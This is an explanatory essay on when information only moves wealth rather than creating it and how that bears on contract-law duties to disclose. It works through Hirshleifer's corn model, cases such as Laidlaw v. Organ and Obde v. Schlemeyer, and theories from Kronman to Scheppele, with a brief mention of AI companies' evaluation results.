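# Disclosure Duties for Information That Redistributes Rather Than Creates Value

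## What does it mean for information to move wealth rather than create it?

A duty to disclose is a legal obligation to volunteer information to someone else, such as a buyer, a shareholder, a regulator or the public. It goes further than the duty not to lie, which a person can meet by staying silent. Legal systems impose disclosure duties in some dealings and not in others, and much of the economic reasoning about where they belong starts from how people use information. Some information helps people make better use of what they own, while other information only helps one person gain at another's expense.

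Suppose a hard frost is heading for a region of orange groves. A grower who hears of it in the afternoon can light heaters and save fruit that would otherwise be lost. A trader who hears of it can buy juice at the old price from someone who has not heard, and sell it for more the next morning. The trader's profit equals the seller's loss, and the trade does not change the number of oranges.

The private value of information is what its holder gains from it, including anything taken from others. Its social value is the net increase in total wealth or welfare from its use. A transfer is a gain to one party matched by an equal loss to another. Productive information lets someone raise total wealth or welfare, while using redistributive information produces only a transfer. Mixed information does both, and the frost warning is mixed once both growers and traders hear it.

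Information is redistributive if it moves wealth without increasing the total, regardless of who deserves the gain. In *Law and Economics*, a widely used textbook, Cooter and Ulen similarly distinguish efficiency, which concerns the size of the total, from distribution, which concerns who gets it. They write that almost all economists favor changes that increase efficiency, but only some take sides on distribution. By the efficiency standard, effort spent obtaining purely redistributive information is wasted whoever ends up richer, because it uses up time and money without increasing the total.

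This distinction matters to AI companies because they test their own models and so have results that outsiders lack. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including dangerous things. A safety evaluation tests how a model behaves and whether its safeguards hold. Both kinds of results can help other people prevent harm, but they can also give a competitor an advantage.

Information is productive if people who learn it would act differently in a way that increases total wealth, and redistributive if their actions would only move wealth from one person to another. This test applies to oranges, mineral rights and software alike. It takes some care to apply because the answer depends on what the people concerned are still free to do, as a model about corn made clear more than fifty years ago.

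### A market in corn

Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (*American Economic Review*, September 1971) assumes perfect markets, in which everybody knows every offer and trading costs nothing. This sets aside the kind of ignorance that economists had recently begun to study, in which buyers and sellers do not know each other's offers and must search for a good price. The people in the model are unsure only of how much they will own in the future and what their investments will yield.

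There is one good, corn, and there are two dates, now and later. Later, the world will be in either state *a*, with probability 0.6, or state *b*, with probability 0.4. Everyone is identical. Each person has 100 units of corn now and will have 200 later in state *a* or 80 in state *b*. Nobody can plant or store corn, but people can trade claims, which are promises to deliver one unit of corn later if a named state occurs and nothing otherwise.

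A person's satisfaction, which economists call utility, depends on the corn that he or she eats now (*c₀*) and later (*c_a* or *c_b*). Hirshleifer's numerical example uses logarithms:

*U* = ln *c₀* + 0.6 ln *c_a* + 0.4 ln *c_b*

Because utility is logarithmic, an extra unit is worth more to someone who has 80 than to someone who has 200, and people are averse to risk.

Since everyone is alike, nobody has a reason to trade, and prices must settle where each person is content to keep their endowment. With this utility function, the price of a claim is its probability multiplied by the ratio of present corn to future corn. A claim on state *a* therefore costs 0.6 × 100/200 = 0.3 units of present corn, and a claim on state *b* costs 0.4 × 100/80 = 0.5. At those prices each endowment is worth 100 + 60 + 40 = 200 units of present corn, and each person's expected utility is 9.5370.

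Suppose one person learns, privately and for certain, that state *a* will occur. That person's 80 claims on state *b* are now worthless, but because nobody else knows this, the person can still sell them for 0.5 each. The sale brings in 40 units, which buy 133.3 more claims on state *a*, so the person will eat 333.3 units later instead of 200. If the news had been that state *b* would occur, the same person would have sold 200 claims on state *a* for 60 units and bought 120 more claims on state *b*, to eat 200 units later instead of 80. Averaged over the two kinds of news, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, expected utility is 10.2100. To get the same improvement without the news, a person would need about 40 percent more corn at both dates.

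Speculation is even more profitable. The informed person puts all 200 units of wealth into claims on the state that is coming, then announces the news. If that is state *a*, the 200 units buy 666.7 claims at 0.3. The announcement raises their price to 0.5, so the holding is worth 333.3 units of present corn, and the speculator can eat 166.7 units now and 333.3 later. If it is state *b*, the 200 units buy 400 claims at 0.5, the announcement raises their price to 1.25, and wealth rises to 500. Expected utility is 10.8830, as much as a person would get from 96 percent more corn at both dates. The plan works only if everyone else learns the news after the speculator has bought and before trading closes, so the speculator has a strong incentive to publish it.

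If everybody learns the state at the same moment, before anyone trades, prices adjust immediately. In state *a*, the price of a claim on that state rises to 0.5 and the price of a claim on state *b* falls to zero. Everyone would like to sell the worthless claims, but nobody will buy them. Each person consumes 100 units now and either 200 or 80 later, with the same probabilities as without the news, so expected utility is again 9.5370.

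| Who is informed | Corn eaten now and later, state *a* | Corn eaten now and later, state *b* | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100, then 200 | 100, then 80 | 9.5370 |
| One person, who rearranges personal claims | 100, then 333.3 | 100, then 200 | 10.2100 |
| One person, who speculates and then publishes | 166.7, then 333.3 | 250, then 200 | 10.8830 |
| Everybody | 100, then 200 | 100, then 80 | 9.5370 |

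The last figure does not change because nobody can act on the news. Knowing which state is coming doesn't help anyone grow more corn or move corn from the good state to the bad one, and no neighbor values corn differently enough to make a trade worthwhile. Hirshleifer wrote that "information is of value only if it can affect action," and concluded that such a community should be willing to pay nothing to an outsider who knows which state is coming.

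The informed individual's gain therefore comes from the other traders. The 133.3 extra units in state *a* are units that other people sold too cheaply and will not eat. In a large market, each of them loses too little to notice. If the informed person also spent real resources on getting the news, the community is poorer by that amount. Hirshleifer compared this to mining gold to enlarge the money supply. Prices adjust to the larger stock, so the smaller one would have served just as well.

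Hirshleifer also mentioned that the holder could profit by selling the information itself. The holder would then not be limited by a personal endowment, and could make far more than from either kind of trading. But anyone can claim to know the future, and Hirshleifer did not discuss how to overcome this difficulty.

### When people still have something to decide

The result changes when corn can be invested. In Hirshleifer's example, each person has one opportunity to give up exactly one unit of present corn and receive 2½ units later in either state *a* or state *b*, but must choose the state in advance.

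*Notes on the Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1967), an earlier working paper that works through the same model in plainer steps, gives the break-even points for investing before any news arrives. Claims on state *a* are priced at 0.3, so investing one unit is worthwhile only if it yields more than 3.3 of them. Claims on state *b* are priced at 0.5, so the investment has to yield more than 2. The yield is 2½, so everyone invests for state *b*, and each person ends up with 99 units now and either 200 later in state *a* or 82.5 in state *b*. This investment shifts prices a little, but not enough to change the choice.

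Suppose one person now learns that state *a* is coming. From the community's point of view, that person's unit of corn should be invested for state *a*, since corn promised in state *b* will never exist. But at the old prices, investing for state *b* is still more profitable. It produces 2½ claims, which sell for 1.25 units of present corn, enough to buy about 4.2 claims on state *a*. Investing directly for state *a* produces only 2½. So the informed person still invests for state *b*, sells the claims before the truth comes out, and eats 337.5 units later. Total output is exactly the same as if nobody had known.

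Publication corrects the error for everyone at once. When all investors know that state *a* is coming, claims on state *b* are worth nothing and claims on state *a* are worth 0.5, so a unit invested for state *a* returns 1.25 units and a unit invested for state *b* returns zero. Everyone switches to investing for state *a*, and each person later eats 202.5 units instead of 200. If the news is state *b*, nothing changes because everyone was already investing correctly. Publication therefore changes the answer to the test, since every investor can act on the news and produce more corn. When only one person knows, that trader's actions just move corn from one person to another.

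With the same logarithmic utility, publication raises each person's expected utility by about 0.0075, while private possession of the same news raises the holder's by about 0.673, some ninety times as much. Hirshleifer concluded that incentives to seek private information remain excessive even where public information does some good. That conclusion holds within the model, but the size of the ratio follows from his choice of a very small investment, one unit in a hundred. A community with most of its wealth dependent on what it planted would gain far more from an early forecast, and the model does not show how closely real communities resemble the example.

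The speculator also wants to publish what he knows. If nobody can produce anything, publishing adds to the waste, because spreading the news uses resources and changes nothing. But if people can still redirect their investments, a timely announcement helps them all, even if it is made for purely selfish reasons. In the 1967 notes Hirshleifer concluded from this, fairly boldly, that private effort probably produces too much information and spreads too little of it. He therefore thought patents sensible, since a patent rewards new information on condition that the inventor publishes it, and he added that subsidizing industrial espionage might also be wise. By 1971 he was more careful, writing that in a world with production there may or may not be too much private investment in information, because the gains from better decisions have to be set against the costs of finding and spreading the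 news.

### Foreknowledge, discovery and the inventor

Hirshleifer used "foreknowledge" to mean knowing early what everyone will eventually see for themselves. The news about the corn harvest is one example, and his standard example is tomorrow's weather. The only advantage of foreknowledge is having it before others do. He used "discovery" to mean learning something that stays hidden unless someone looks for it, such as the properties of a material, a physical law, or the millionth digit of π.

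He illustrated discovery with an imaginary alloy whose melting point is so high that it would make thermonuclear power extremely cheap. Such an alloy is either possible or not, and waiting will not reveal which. There will be good news only if the alloy is possible and somebody succeeds in making it, so the probability of good news is lower than the probability that the alloy is possible. Someone deciding whether to build a factory that depends on cheap power has to use the lower probability. That person can learn little from the absence of news, because there would be none if the alloy were impossible or if nobody had found it yet.

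A person who privately learns that the alloy works can still do what the person with the harvest news did, which is to buy what will rise, sell what will fall, and then make the news public. Hirshleifer therefore extended his conclusion to this case. The chance to profit at other people's expense gives a reason to do research that is separate from the research's usefulness, so the total incentive may exceed the social value. He was right to hedge this more heavily than his result for foreknowledge. The harvest comes in whether or not anyone predicts it, so a missing forecast leads at most to a badly planned season, whereas the whole benefit of cheap power is lost for as long as nobody looks for the alloy.

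In the older view, which Hirshleifer associated with a 1962 essay by Kenneth Arrow on invention, a market produces too little information. Once an idea is out, others can use it without paying, so its finder captures only a fraction of the benefit and will spend less on the search than the benefit would justify. Patents are the usual remedy. In the ideal case, the holder of a permanent patent charges every user exactly what the invention is worth to that user. The inventor then collects the entire social benefit, so private and social value are equal.

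Hirshleifer's counterexample was Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794. Whitney and his partners spent years and a good deal of money prosecuting people who copied the machine, with little success. The traditional lesson is that weak patents discourage inventors. But Whitney could also have profited by trading on what he knew about the gin's effects, though apparently he did not. He was the first to know that it was bound to affect the price of cotton, the value of land that could grow it and of the enslaved people who worked that land, the business of warehouses and shippers, the value of sites along the transport routes, and the prospects of the wool trade.

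In the example, an invention has two kinds of effects. Its technological effects are the real improvements, which include both the savings on existing output and the value of the additional output that lower costs make worthwhile. Its pecuniary effects are purely transfers of wealth caused by price changes. An inventor who learns of the invention before others can capture some of each. If a perfect patent already gives the inventor the whole technological benefit, any speculative profits are overpayment.

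The amount of value an invention creates does not determine how much wealth it moves. Hirshleifer noted that a minor improvement in locomotive design might lead railroad planners to choose an entirely different route, which would drastically change land values along both routes. A large improvement could also leave prices almost unchanged. Real inventors also face limits that the corn market lacks. They may have little money to speculate with, and they have trouble selling a secret to richer people without giving it away. They also can't bet on their own invention in isolation. Whitney could not be sure that cotton would fall in price, because many other things affect its price and no market would have insured him against them.

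Hirshleifer called his position agnostic. The profits from transfers may be more than enough to motivate invention, or may fall far short. The leakiness of ideas is therefore not enough to show, as the older view held, that too few people look for them. We also need to know how much the finder can make from being first in the particular case.

Disagreement makes the excess worse. Hirshleifer's example is a horse race, which he treated as research to identify the fastest horse. Suppose the race costs $100 to run and the knowledge is worth $5 to society because it helps improve the breed. An owner who is sure his horse will win expects to make $90 from betting on it, which is too little to pay for the race alone. Two such owners expect $180 between them, so they will gladly share the cost, even though at least one of them is mistaken. The owners are paying for information that everyone will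 receive, which shows that making information public is not always enough to prevent waste.

### Which assumptions carry the result

The strongest of these findings, that public news has no value when people can only trade, assumes that everyone is identical and the market is perfect. Hirshleifer acknowledged both assumptions. He granted that where buyers and sellers do not know each other's offers, information that helps them find one another benefits everyone, and that markets tend to undersupply benefits of this kind. Where people differ in what they own, news that arrives before they have traded can leave them worse off, because nobody can insure against a loss that is already certain.

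Even under Hirshleifer's assumptions, his result is narrower than a quick reading suggests. In *The Value of Information in Impersonal and Personal Markets*, Jaffe and Rubinstein agreed that in his market new public information has no social value and new private information has private value. But they added that spreading private information someone already holds has social value, even in pure exchange, where people can trade but not produce. They held that, for the same reason, producing private information can do harm even when it costs nothing.

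The corn figures show one way this can happen. In state *a*, the informed person's corn rises from 200 units to 333.3, and their utility rises by 0.51. The extra 133.3 units come from people who had about 200 each, and their combined utility falls by 0.67. In state *b*, the gain is 0.92 and the combined loss is 1.50. The corn is only transferred, since the total amount does not change. But hungry people value a unit more than well-fed people do, so an uneven division of the same harvest yields less welfare than an even one. People who did not know which of them would receive the private news would all prefer that nobody received it. If someone already has it, they would prefer to hear it too, before trading starts.

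Hirshleifer's argument is about whether anyone should spend resources on finding information that only moves wealth, while Jaffe and Rubinstein's is about what should happen to such information once it exists. The difference matters a good deal for disclosure duties, because it may have been a waste to look for a fact and still be a good idea to share it.

Jaffe and Rubinstein also considered what they called personal markets, where each participant knows something about the others' economic circumstances. Private information is worth less in these markets, and under some further conditions neither producing nor spreading it has any private or social value. In impersonal markets, they thought a holder of information would do better to sell it than to trade on it, provided that a market for information could be organized efficiently. Hirshleifer had already encountered the difficulty of organizing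 such a market.

A more damaging objection, from Stiglitz's *Information and Capital Markets* (1981), is that the people who trade with the informed person are remarkably naive. They would have done better to keep what they owned, and over time they ought to notice this. Slightly cleverer traders would treat a rising price as a sign that somebody knows something, and then the market would clear only at a price at which nobody trades. More than one person could also do the research. If two people find out the same thing and compete, they will bid the price up to its true level, so neither makes a profit and both lose what they spent on the research. Stiglitz concluded that Hirshleifer's case for excessive spending on information requires that the uninformed traders be irrational and that one trader have a monopoly on the information.

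Much of the corn model survives this objection. The monopoly condition is easier to meet than it sounds. Stiglitz noted in a footnote that whoever gets the news first holds a temporary monopoly, and the speculator in the model had only a short lead. He also attributed most stock market trading to the irrationality of some investors and the efforts of others to exploit it, so by his own account there are naive traders to profit from. And he agreed that the private returns to acquiring and spreading information differ markedly from the social returns. His objection does, however, remove any assurance that the private reward is always large. Where several parties are about to learn the same thing, or where the uninformed are wary enough to stop trading, the gain from having the information may shrink to nothing.

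Later work has mostly relaxed the assumption that people are alike. In *Information acquisition with heterogeneous valuations*, people value an asset differently and try to learn from its market price. When one group gathers more information, the price moves toward that group's valuation and becomes a worse guide for everyone else, who must then do more research of their own. The amount of private research is typically not the best for society. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025) belongs to a line of work that began with Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin in 2002, in which public information can lower welfare whenever private and social incentives diverge. In its model, differences in how people are connected are enough to turn a gain from information into a loss.

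Policy on this remains unsettled. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026) describe proposals to subsidize acquiring information, on the ground that everyone benefits from it, and opposing proposals to tax transactions to discourage speculation by people with private knowledge. They write that the welfare effects of such measures remain largely unexplored.

### Why one fact can fall on either side

In the corn model, the same fact, which state is coming, is redistributive in one version and mixed in another, depending on whether the people who hear it still have to decide how to invest. News of state *a* adds 2½ units per person if it comes the day before investors commit their unit of corn, but only moves prices if it comes the day after. Who hears it also matters, since a single informed investor who faces the old prices has no reason to invest correctly. A label such as "weather forecast" or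 "test result" is therefore a poor guide to whether information creates wealth or only moves it. Similarly, in a bargain between two people, a buyer's private knowledge of a piece of land may lead to a better use of it or only to a lower price.

Employers' knowledge of workers' ability is a good modern example. In *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026), workers spend resources to show employers their ability and get better terms in return. The social value of what employers learn may be higher or lower than this private value, or zero, depending on what firms can do with the knowledge. A firm that can fit its investment to each worker will produce more than one that treats everyone as average, and the net gain is this extra output minus what workers spent on signaling. The extra output is larger where abilities vary widely. Where workers are nearly alike, a firm that learns their exact abilities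 has almost nothing to change, and the resources spent on signals mostly determine which workers earn more.

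## When does contract law require a party to share what it knows?

Philosophers debated whether a party to a bargain may keep valuable news from the other side long before economists studied information. Cicero discussed a merchant who reaches Rhodes with a cargo of grain during a shortage, knowing that many more ships are close behind. The Stoic philosopher Diogenes thought the merchant could sell at the going price without mentioning the other ships, while Antipater, also a Stoic, thought this was bad faith. The U.S. Supreme Court took up the problem in *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), a dispute over tobacco, and scholars still disagree about what principle the decision rests on.

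### News of peace in New Orleans

In February 1815 the United States was at war with Britain, and a naval blockade was holding down the price of tobacco in New Orleans. On the evening of Saturday, February 18, Hector Organ was bargaining with Francis Girault, of the merchant house Peter Laidlaw & Co., over 111 hogsheads (large barrels) of tobacco. That night three men brought news from the British fleet that negotiators had signed a peace treaty at Ghent. One of them published it in a handbill at eight o'clock on Sunday morning. Another man's brother, who had a one-third share in the profits of Organ's purchase, told Organ before the handbill appeared.

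Organ called on Girault soon after sunrise. Girault, who had not heard the news, asked whether there was any news that would raise the price. The trial judge found no evidence that Organ said anything to mislead Girault, and the sellers' lawyer later described Organ as silent. They closed the deal at $7,544.69, and Girault handed over the bill between eight and nine. The news raised the value of the tobacco by 30 to 50 percent, or roughly $2,300 to $3,800 on this lot. Organ sued, saying the sellers had taken the tobacco back by force on Monday.

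The trial judge told the jury to find for Organ. On appeal, the sellers' lawyer argued that staying silent when asked a direct question is as deceptive as lying, and that the messengers had monopolized the news until it was too late for Girault to save himself. Organ's lawyer answered that all his client had done was get up early. He called the other side's standard "a romantic equality" because two parties never know exactly the same facts or draw the same inferences from them.

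In a short opinion by Chief Justice Marshall, the Court held that Organ was not bound to share the news, because it would be difficult to keep the opposite rule within proper limits "where the means of intelligence are equally accessible to both parties." But each party must take care not to say or do anything that tends to impose on the other. The trial judge should have let the jury decide whether Organ had done so, and the Court therefore reversed the judgment in Organ's favor and ordered a new trial.

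The printed report of the case includes a long note from the French jurist Pothier, who separated what conscience requires from what a court should enforce. He could not excuse a merchant who sold grain for 100 livres knowing that it would be worth 20 in two days. Yet he had no doubt that a court should reject the buyer's claim, and he wrote of sales generally that commerce would suffer if people could easily undo their contracts. Other writers he cited saw the profit as a fair reward for reaching port first, but early arrival justifies only part of it. If the Rhodians had known about the fleet, they would still have paid a high price for two days' bread, and the early arrival was worth no more than that to them. Anything more the merchant earned by his silence was a transfer from them to him.

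### The present American rule

Section 161 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981) treats silence about a known fact as a statement that the fact does not exist, but only in four situations. Three of these are when a party must speak to keep an earlier statement from becoming misleading, when speaking would correct the other side's mistake about what a written document contains or means, and when the two sides have a relationship of trust and confidence. The Restatement is a summary of the common law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Courts often follow it but do not have to.

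The remaining situation, in section 161(b), covers strangers dealing at arm's length. It applies when one party knows the other is mistaken about a basic assumption of the contract and silence would fall short of good faith and "reasonable standards of fair dealing." Wonnell (1991) complained in *The Structure of a General Theory of Nondisclosure* that statements this vague can take on any meaning.

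Two illustrations to the section show when the Institute would let a buyer stay silent. In illustration 10, a buyer learns from government surveys that land contains valuable minerals, knows that the owner is unaware of them, and buys without mentioning them. The contract stands. In illustration 11, the buyer learns the same thing by trespassing on the land, and the owner may undo the sale. Kull, in *Unilateral Mistake* (1992), pairs the trespasser with an English judge's example of a dealer who is hired to clean a painting and scrapes off some paint to look for a famous signature. Buyers' general freedom to stay silent goes back at least to *Fox v. Mackreth* (1788), in which an English court said that a buyer who knew of a mine under a farm could pay the price of farmland.

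Sellers must disclose more than buyers. Wonnell contrasts a 1982 West Virginia case, in which the seller of a house had to reveal that it stood on filled ground, with a 1942 South Carolina case, in which the buyer of some land could keep quiet about a lime deposit. Courts have also tended to be stricter about intrinsic facts, which concern the thing for sale, than about extrinsic facts, which concern the market, such as news of peace. They also distinguish latent defects, which a reasonable inspection would miss, from patent defects, which a buyer can see.

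The leading case on latent defects is *Obde v. Schlemeyer*, decided by the Supreme Court of Washington in 1960. The Schlemeyers bought an apartment house in Spokane in April 1954 and soon found termites. A pest control specialist told them that a complete job meant taking up the floors of a basement apartment and treating the cement underneath, but they did not want to pay for that. He refused to guarantee his work and said that only a year of regular inspections would show whether it had succeeded. His repairs had removed all visible signs of damage by November, when the Schlemeyers sold the building to the Obdes, who did not ask about termites. The court held that the sellers should have disclosed the problem even without being asked, because it was hidden and dangerous, and upheld damages of $3,950.

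The Schlemeyers had relied on *Neil W. Swinton v. Whitinsville Savings Bank* (1942), a Massachusetts decision that reached the opposite result on very similar facts. The judges admitted the buyer's complaint had some moral appeal, but thought the law "cannot provide special rules for termites."

Lawyers somewhat loosely call all of this the duty to disclose. *Disclosure*, a chapter written for the *Oxford Handbook of Regulatory Contract Law*, separates duties whose breach is a legal wrong from rules that only attach a consequence to silence. Under section 161, the usual consequence is that the uninformed party may escape the contract, whereas the Obdes sued for fraud and collected money. In either case, a party that wants to keep the benefit of the bargain has to disclose what it knows.

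### Kronman's argument from the cost of finding out

*Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts* (Kronman, 1978) is the most influential attempt to find a single principle behind these results. It starts from an apparent contradiction in how courts treat mistakes. Courts will release a bidder whose arithmetic slip is obvious to the other side, which in effect requires the other side to point it out. Yet they also let some people knowingly profit from the other side's mistake.

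Kronman reasoned that the cost of mistakes is lowest when the risk falls on whoever can get the relevant information at the lowest cost. That is usually the mistaken party, who can reread the plans or check the sums. But if the other party already knows of the error, it costs even less for that party to point it out.

Kronman's main contribution was to explain why this does not require disclosure everywhere. Some people acquire information by deliberate search, which takes money and effort. If they have to give the results to the other party, the price adjusts and they earn nothing from the search. Expecting this, they will not search, and society will have less information than it should. Kronman therefore treated the right to stay silent as a kind of property right, which people need for the same reason a farmer needs a right to the crop. Other people acquire information casually, while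 doing something else. They would have it whether or not the law rewarded them, so a duty to disclose does not reduce the information society has.

The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's decision in *Neill v. Shamburg* (1893) fits this argument well. Shamburg owned a share of an undeveloped 200-acre oil lease and bought his co-owner's share. He was also producing oil from a 50-acre tract next door, where one well had yielded as much as 75 barrels, and he had told his employees to refer all questions to him. A witness said that Shamburg had spent close to $150,000 developing the area and resented people who wanted to pry into his business. The court concluded that he was only trying to enjoy the benefit of his enterprise, and said that without exceptional circumstances "it is the right of every man to keep his business to himself." The case is a weaker precedent than this sentence suggests, because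 the judges had already found that the price was adequate, which was enough to defeat the claim, and dealt with the rest briefly.

The termite case fits Kronman's argument less neatly. The Schlemeyers paid a specialist for much of what they knew, but they hired him to save their own building, and would have had good reason to do so even if they later had to pass on his advice. Kronman's argument depends on whether the chance to stay silent was part of the reason for searching, and paying for the search does not show that it was.

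### A survey for ore

An invented example shows how the argument works and where it fails. A piece of land is worth 50 as pasture, but has a one in ten chance of containing ore, which would make it worth 150. The owner has never thought about ore and will sell for 50. A prospective buyer can find out for certain with a survey that costs 5.

If the buyer may stay silent, the survey gives a one-in-ten chance of gaining 100, worth 10 on average. That exceeds the survey's cost of 5, so the buyer commissions it. If the buyer has to report the result, an owner who learns of ore will ask for 150. The buyer would then lose the 5 spent on the survey even if it found ore, so the buyer doesn't commission it. Any ore stays in the ground, and the owner, whom the duty was supposed to protect, still has land that sells for 50.

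Suppose nobody else would ever have found the ore. The survey then has a one-in-ten chance of adding 100 to society's wealth, so its social value is also 10. The private and social gains are equal, and Kronman's rule gives the right answer.

Now suppose a public survey will reveal the ore next month, and nobody could start mining before then. The buyer's private gain is still 10, because this month the owner will still sell for 50. But the social gain is zero. The same ore will come out of the ground on the same day, and the only difference is who gets the money, so the 5 spent on the buyer's own survey is wasted.

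Most real cases lie somewhere between. If *q* is the probability that someone else would have found the ore in time, the social gain from the survey is

10 × (1 − *q*)

and the survey is worth its cost of 5 only if *q* is less than one half. The buyer's gain does not depend on *q* at all, at least while the owner remains unsuspecting.

Kronman's test cannot distinguish these situations, because the buyer searches deliberately and pays the same price in all of them. People also search deliberately for redistributive information, as the speculators in Hirshleifer's model did. A right to silence encourages that search as much as it encourages the search for useful information.

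### Protecting only productive information

In their textbook, Cooter and Ulen fix the test by letting people stay silent about facts that help create value, but not about facts that only redistribute it. They would also require everyone to disclose dangers. In the example, the buyer could stay silent about ore that nobody else would have found, but would have to reveal ore that others were about to find.

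Dangers need a separate rule because warnings are among the most productive kinds of information, and a rule that protected silence about productive facts would otherwise have protected the Schlemeyers. In a sale, the new owner has to know the fact for anyone to benefit from it. A buyer who knows about ore can buy the land and dig without telling anybody. But if a seller who knows about termites stays silent, the new owner won't know to treat the building, and the damage will get worse. This also explains much of why the law is stricter with sellers than with buyers.

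Kötz (2000), in *Precontractual Duties of Disclosure*, compares cases from several European countries, finds their legal formulas nearly as vague as the American ones, and proposes a narrower protection. Under his proposal, a negotiating party must volunteer whatever is material to the other's decision, unless the information is productive and was costly to obtain. This exception does not cover someone hired to find the information and hand it over, such as a surveyor working for the owner.

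Requiring both conditions removes rewards that don't affect anyone's behavior. A walker who happens upon an outcrop of ore has productive information but needed no reward to find it, so Kötz's rule would require the walker to tell the owner before buying the land. The rule would probably also change the result in illustration 10, where the buyer only had to read a government survey, unless finding and interpreting such surveys takes significant work.

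*Laidlaw* is a harder test for all these rules, because the facts favor the sellers under each of them. Organ did not search for the news; his partner's brother brought it from the fleet. He also could not do anything useful with it, since a handbill would make it public within an hour or two, and no one would ship, plant or store tobacco differently because Organ knew at sunrise instead of at eight. This was foreknowledge in Hirshleifer's sense, and Organ's gain of $2,300 to $3,800 was a transfer. On these facts, Kronman's distinction, Cooter and Ulen's rule and Kötz's version would all have required Organ to speak.

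The best defense of the decision is that courts should judge by broad types of information rather than the facts of a single case. Krawiec and Zeiler (2005), in *Common-Law Disclosure Duties and the Sin of Omission*, note that Kronman thought market information usually, though not always, came from deliberate search. Merchants who pay for early news from abroad may use it to send goods where people need them, and requiring them to disclose it would discourage this. But early news is often worth paying for even when it arrives too late to redirect any goods, so protecting market news in general also protects a good deal of wasteful spending. Marshall gave a more modest reason: he doubted that a court could keep a duty to disclose within limits, and a rule that depends on *q* would require judges to decide what would have happened if nobody had looked.

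### Consent and fairness

Many legal scholars think that efficiency is the wrong place to start. Those who base contract on consent ask whether both parties really agreed to the exchange. Kull gives the example of a 1990 dispute over a baseball card. An Illinois shop had marked the card "1200/.", meaning $1,200, but an inexperienced clerk read this as $12.00 and sold the card to a twelve-year-old collector. If the boy knew that the owner was not offering the card for $12, Kull says, there was no contract, because the owner never agreed to that price. But if the owner had offered it for $12 because he didn't know what it was worth, the sale would stand, even if the boy knew its value.

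The transfer of $1,188 is the same in both versions, so the economic distinction has trouble explaining why the law treats them differently. Kull thinks that the traditional rule explains the decided cases better than its modern rivals do. He adds that it is so cheap to apply that it may even be more efficient than rules designed for efficiency. (The parties settled just before the judge was due to rule, and agreed to auction the card for charity.)

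Barnett's *Rational Bargaining Theory and Contract* (1992) addresses which rules should fill gaps in a contract. The philosopher Jules Coleman had proposed using the rules that rational, self-interested parties would have agreed to beforehand. Barnett accepted that such an imaginary bargain may be useful evidence of what the parties meant, but denied that it can be the reason to hold them to anything. Under his consent theory, parties are bound because they showed an intention to be legally bound. If a background rule is easy to learn and contract around, parties who say nothing have accepted it. If it isn't, courts should use rules that match the parties' ordinary expectations.

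Coleman had already objected to arguments of this kind. If signing a contract means accepting the court's background rules, he argued, it means accepting any rules, including obnoxious ones, and most people have no real choice among legal systems. Barnett's appeal to ordinary expectations answers the first point fairly well, but it also makes the duty to disclose depend on local custom. Girault had a good complaint if New Orleans merchants expected an honest answer to a direct question, but none if they all expected one another to keep market news to themselves.

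Barnett also argued that Coleman and Kronman had overlooked an important function of the holding in *Laidlaw*. He offered a definition of fraud that allows people to profit from some kinds of undisclosed information. An economist can reply that consent does not settle which rule to adopt. Like the people in the corn market, two merchants who did not know which of them would hear of the peace first might well agree in advance to share the news. Coleman and two colleagues suggested in 1989 that a rule permitting silence may not be efficient in itself but may be justified by the cost of enforcing disclosure.

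Fairness theories continue Cicero's side of the argument. The best developed is in Kim Lane Scheppele's *Legal Secrets* (1988), which bases the duty to disclose on whether the two parties had equal access to the information. *Taking Information Seriously* (Craswell 2006) illustrates her distinction between deep and shallow secrets with a seller whose land is about to fall under a new zoning restriction. If the restriction is so unusual that the buyer has no reason to think of the risk, it is a deep secret, and the seller must reveal it. If the buyer knows that zoning rules sometimes change, it is a shallow secret. The seller may then keep quiet about anything the buyer could have found out as easily, but must disclose anything learned through a special advantage, such as a friendship with the head of the zoning board.

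Marshall's own reason for the result in *Laidlaw* seems to be equal access, but that describes the facts poorly, because for about an hour the news was available only to people who knew one of three men. Organ's lawyer insisted that Girault could have had it too if he had been as diligent or as lucky. A fairness theorist would dispute the appeal to luck.

The economic objection to equal access is that it would discourage surveys. An owner who knows nothing about geology has worse access to the ore than a mining company, but if the company had to tell the owner what it found, no company would look. Scheppele's supporters can answer that an owner who could have hired a surveyor did have equal access. They must then specify how much expense is compatible with equal access, which returns them to the question of cost with which Kronman began. The two approaches mostly agree where information is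 redistributive. For example, a seller who learns something through a friendship with the head of the zoning board doesn't need to be rewarded for learning it.

### What a party would have to say

Craswell objects that these theories treat disclosure as something a party either does or does not do, an approach that fails once somebody has to write the rule. A party can communicate any fact more or less effectively, depending on its wording and prominence, and each additional disclosure can distract from a more important one. In the zoning example, whoever writes the rule must decide whether the seller should hand over a transcript of the conversation with the head of the board or a numerical probability of a change, and, if a probability, how the seller should arrive at it.

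*Obde* raises the same difficulty. The Schlemeyers could have told the Obdes that the building had once had termites and that a specialist had treated it. This would have been true, and it would probably have reassured the buyers. But the buyers needed to know that the sellers had declined part of the treatment and that the specialist would not vouch for the rest.

Craswell also points out that Kronman's central case, in which one party invests heavily in finding out what something is worth and then resists sharing the answer, is relatively rare in the case law. Much more often, the defendant learned an unwelcome fact in the ordinary course of business and did not mention it. Scholars have mostly debated when a right to silence is necessary to encourage research, even though most plaintiffs are people who bought something defective.

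### What courts actually do

Most writers support their theories with a few well-known cases. Krawiec and Zeiler instead did what they describe as the first statistical study of the subject. They coded 466 decisions from a wide range of jurisdictions over more than two hundred years, and examined how twenty variables related to whether the court imposed a duty to disclose. The variables covered the type of information and transaction, how the informed party had acquired the information and behaved, and who the uninformed party was.

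As conventional wisdom holds, courts were more likely to require disclosure of latent defects than of patent ones, and more likely to require it between parties in a fiduciary or confidential relationship. Whether the informed party had acquired the information casually or deliberately, which is central to Kronman's theory, made no significant difference on its own. Neither did unequal access to the information, which is central to Scheppele's. But courts were significantly more likely to impose a duty to disclose when one party had acquired the information casually and the other had no equal chance to get it.

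They also found that courts have become less likely over time to impose a duty to disclose, although lawyers generally believe the opposite. In *Obde*, the Washington judges quoted a law professor who described a modern trend toward requiring parties to speak whenever silence would be unfair. A few famous decisions may have misled lawyers about the rest.

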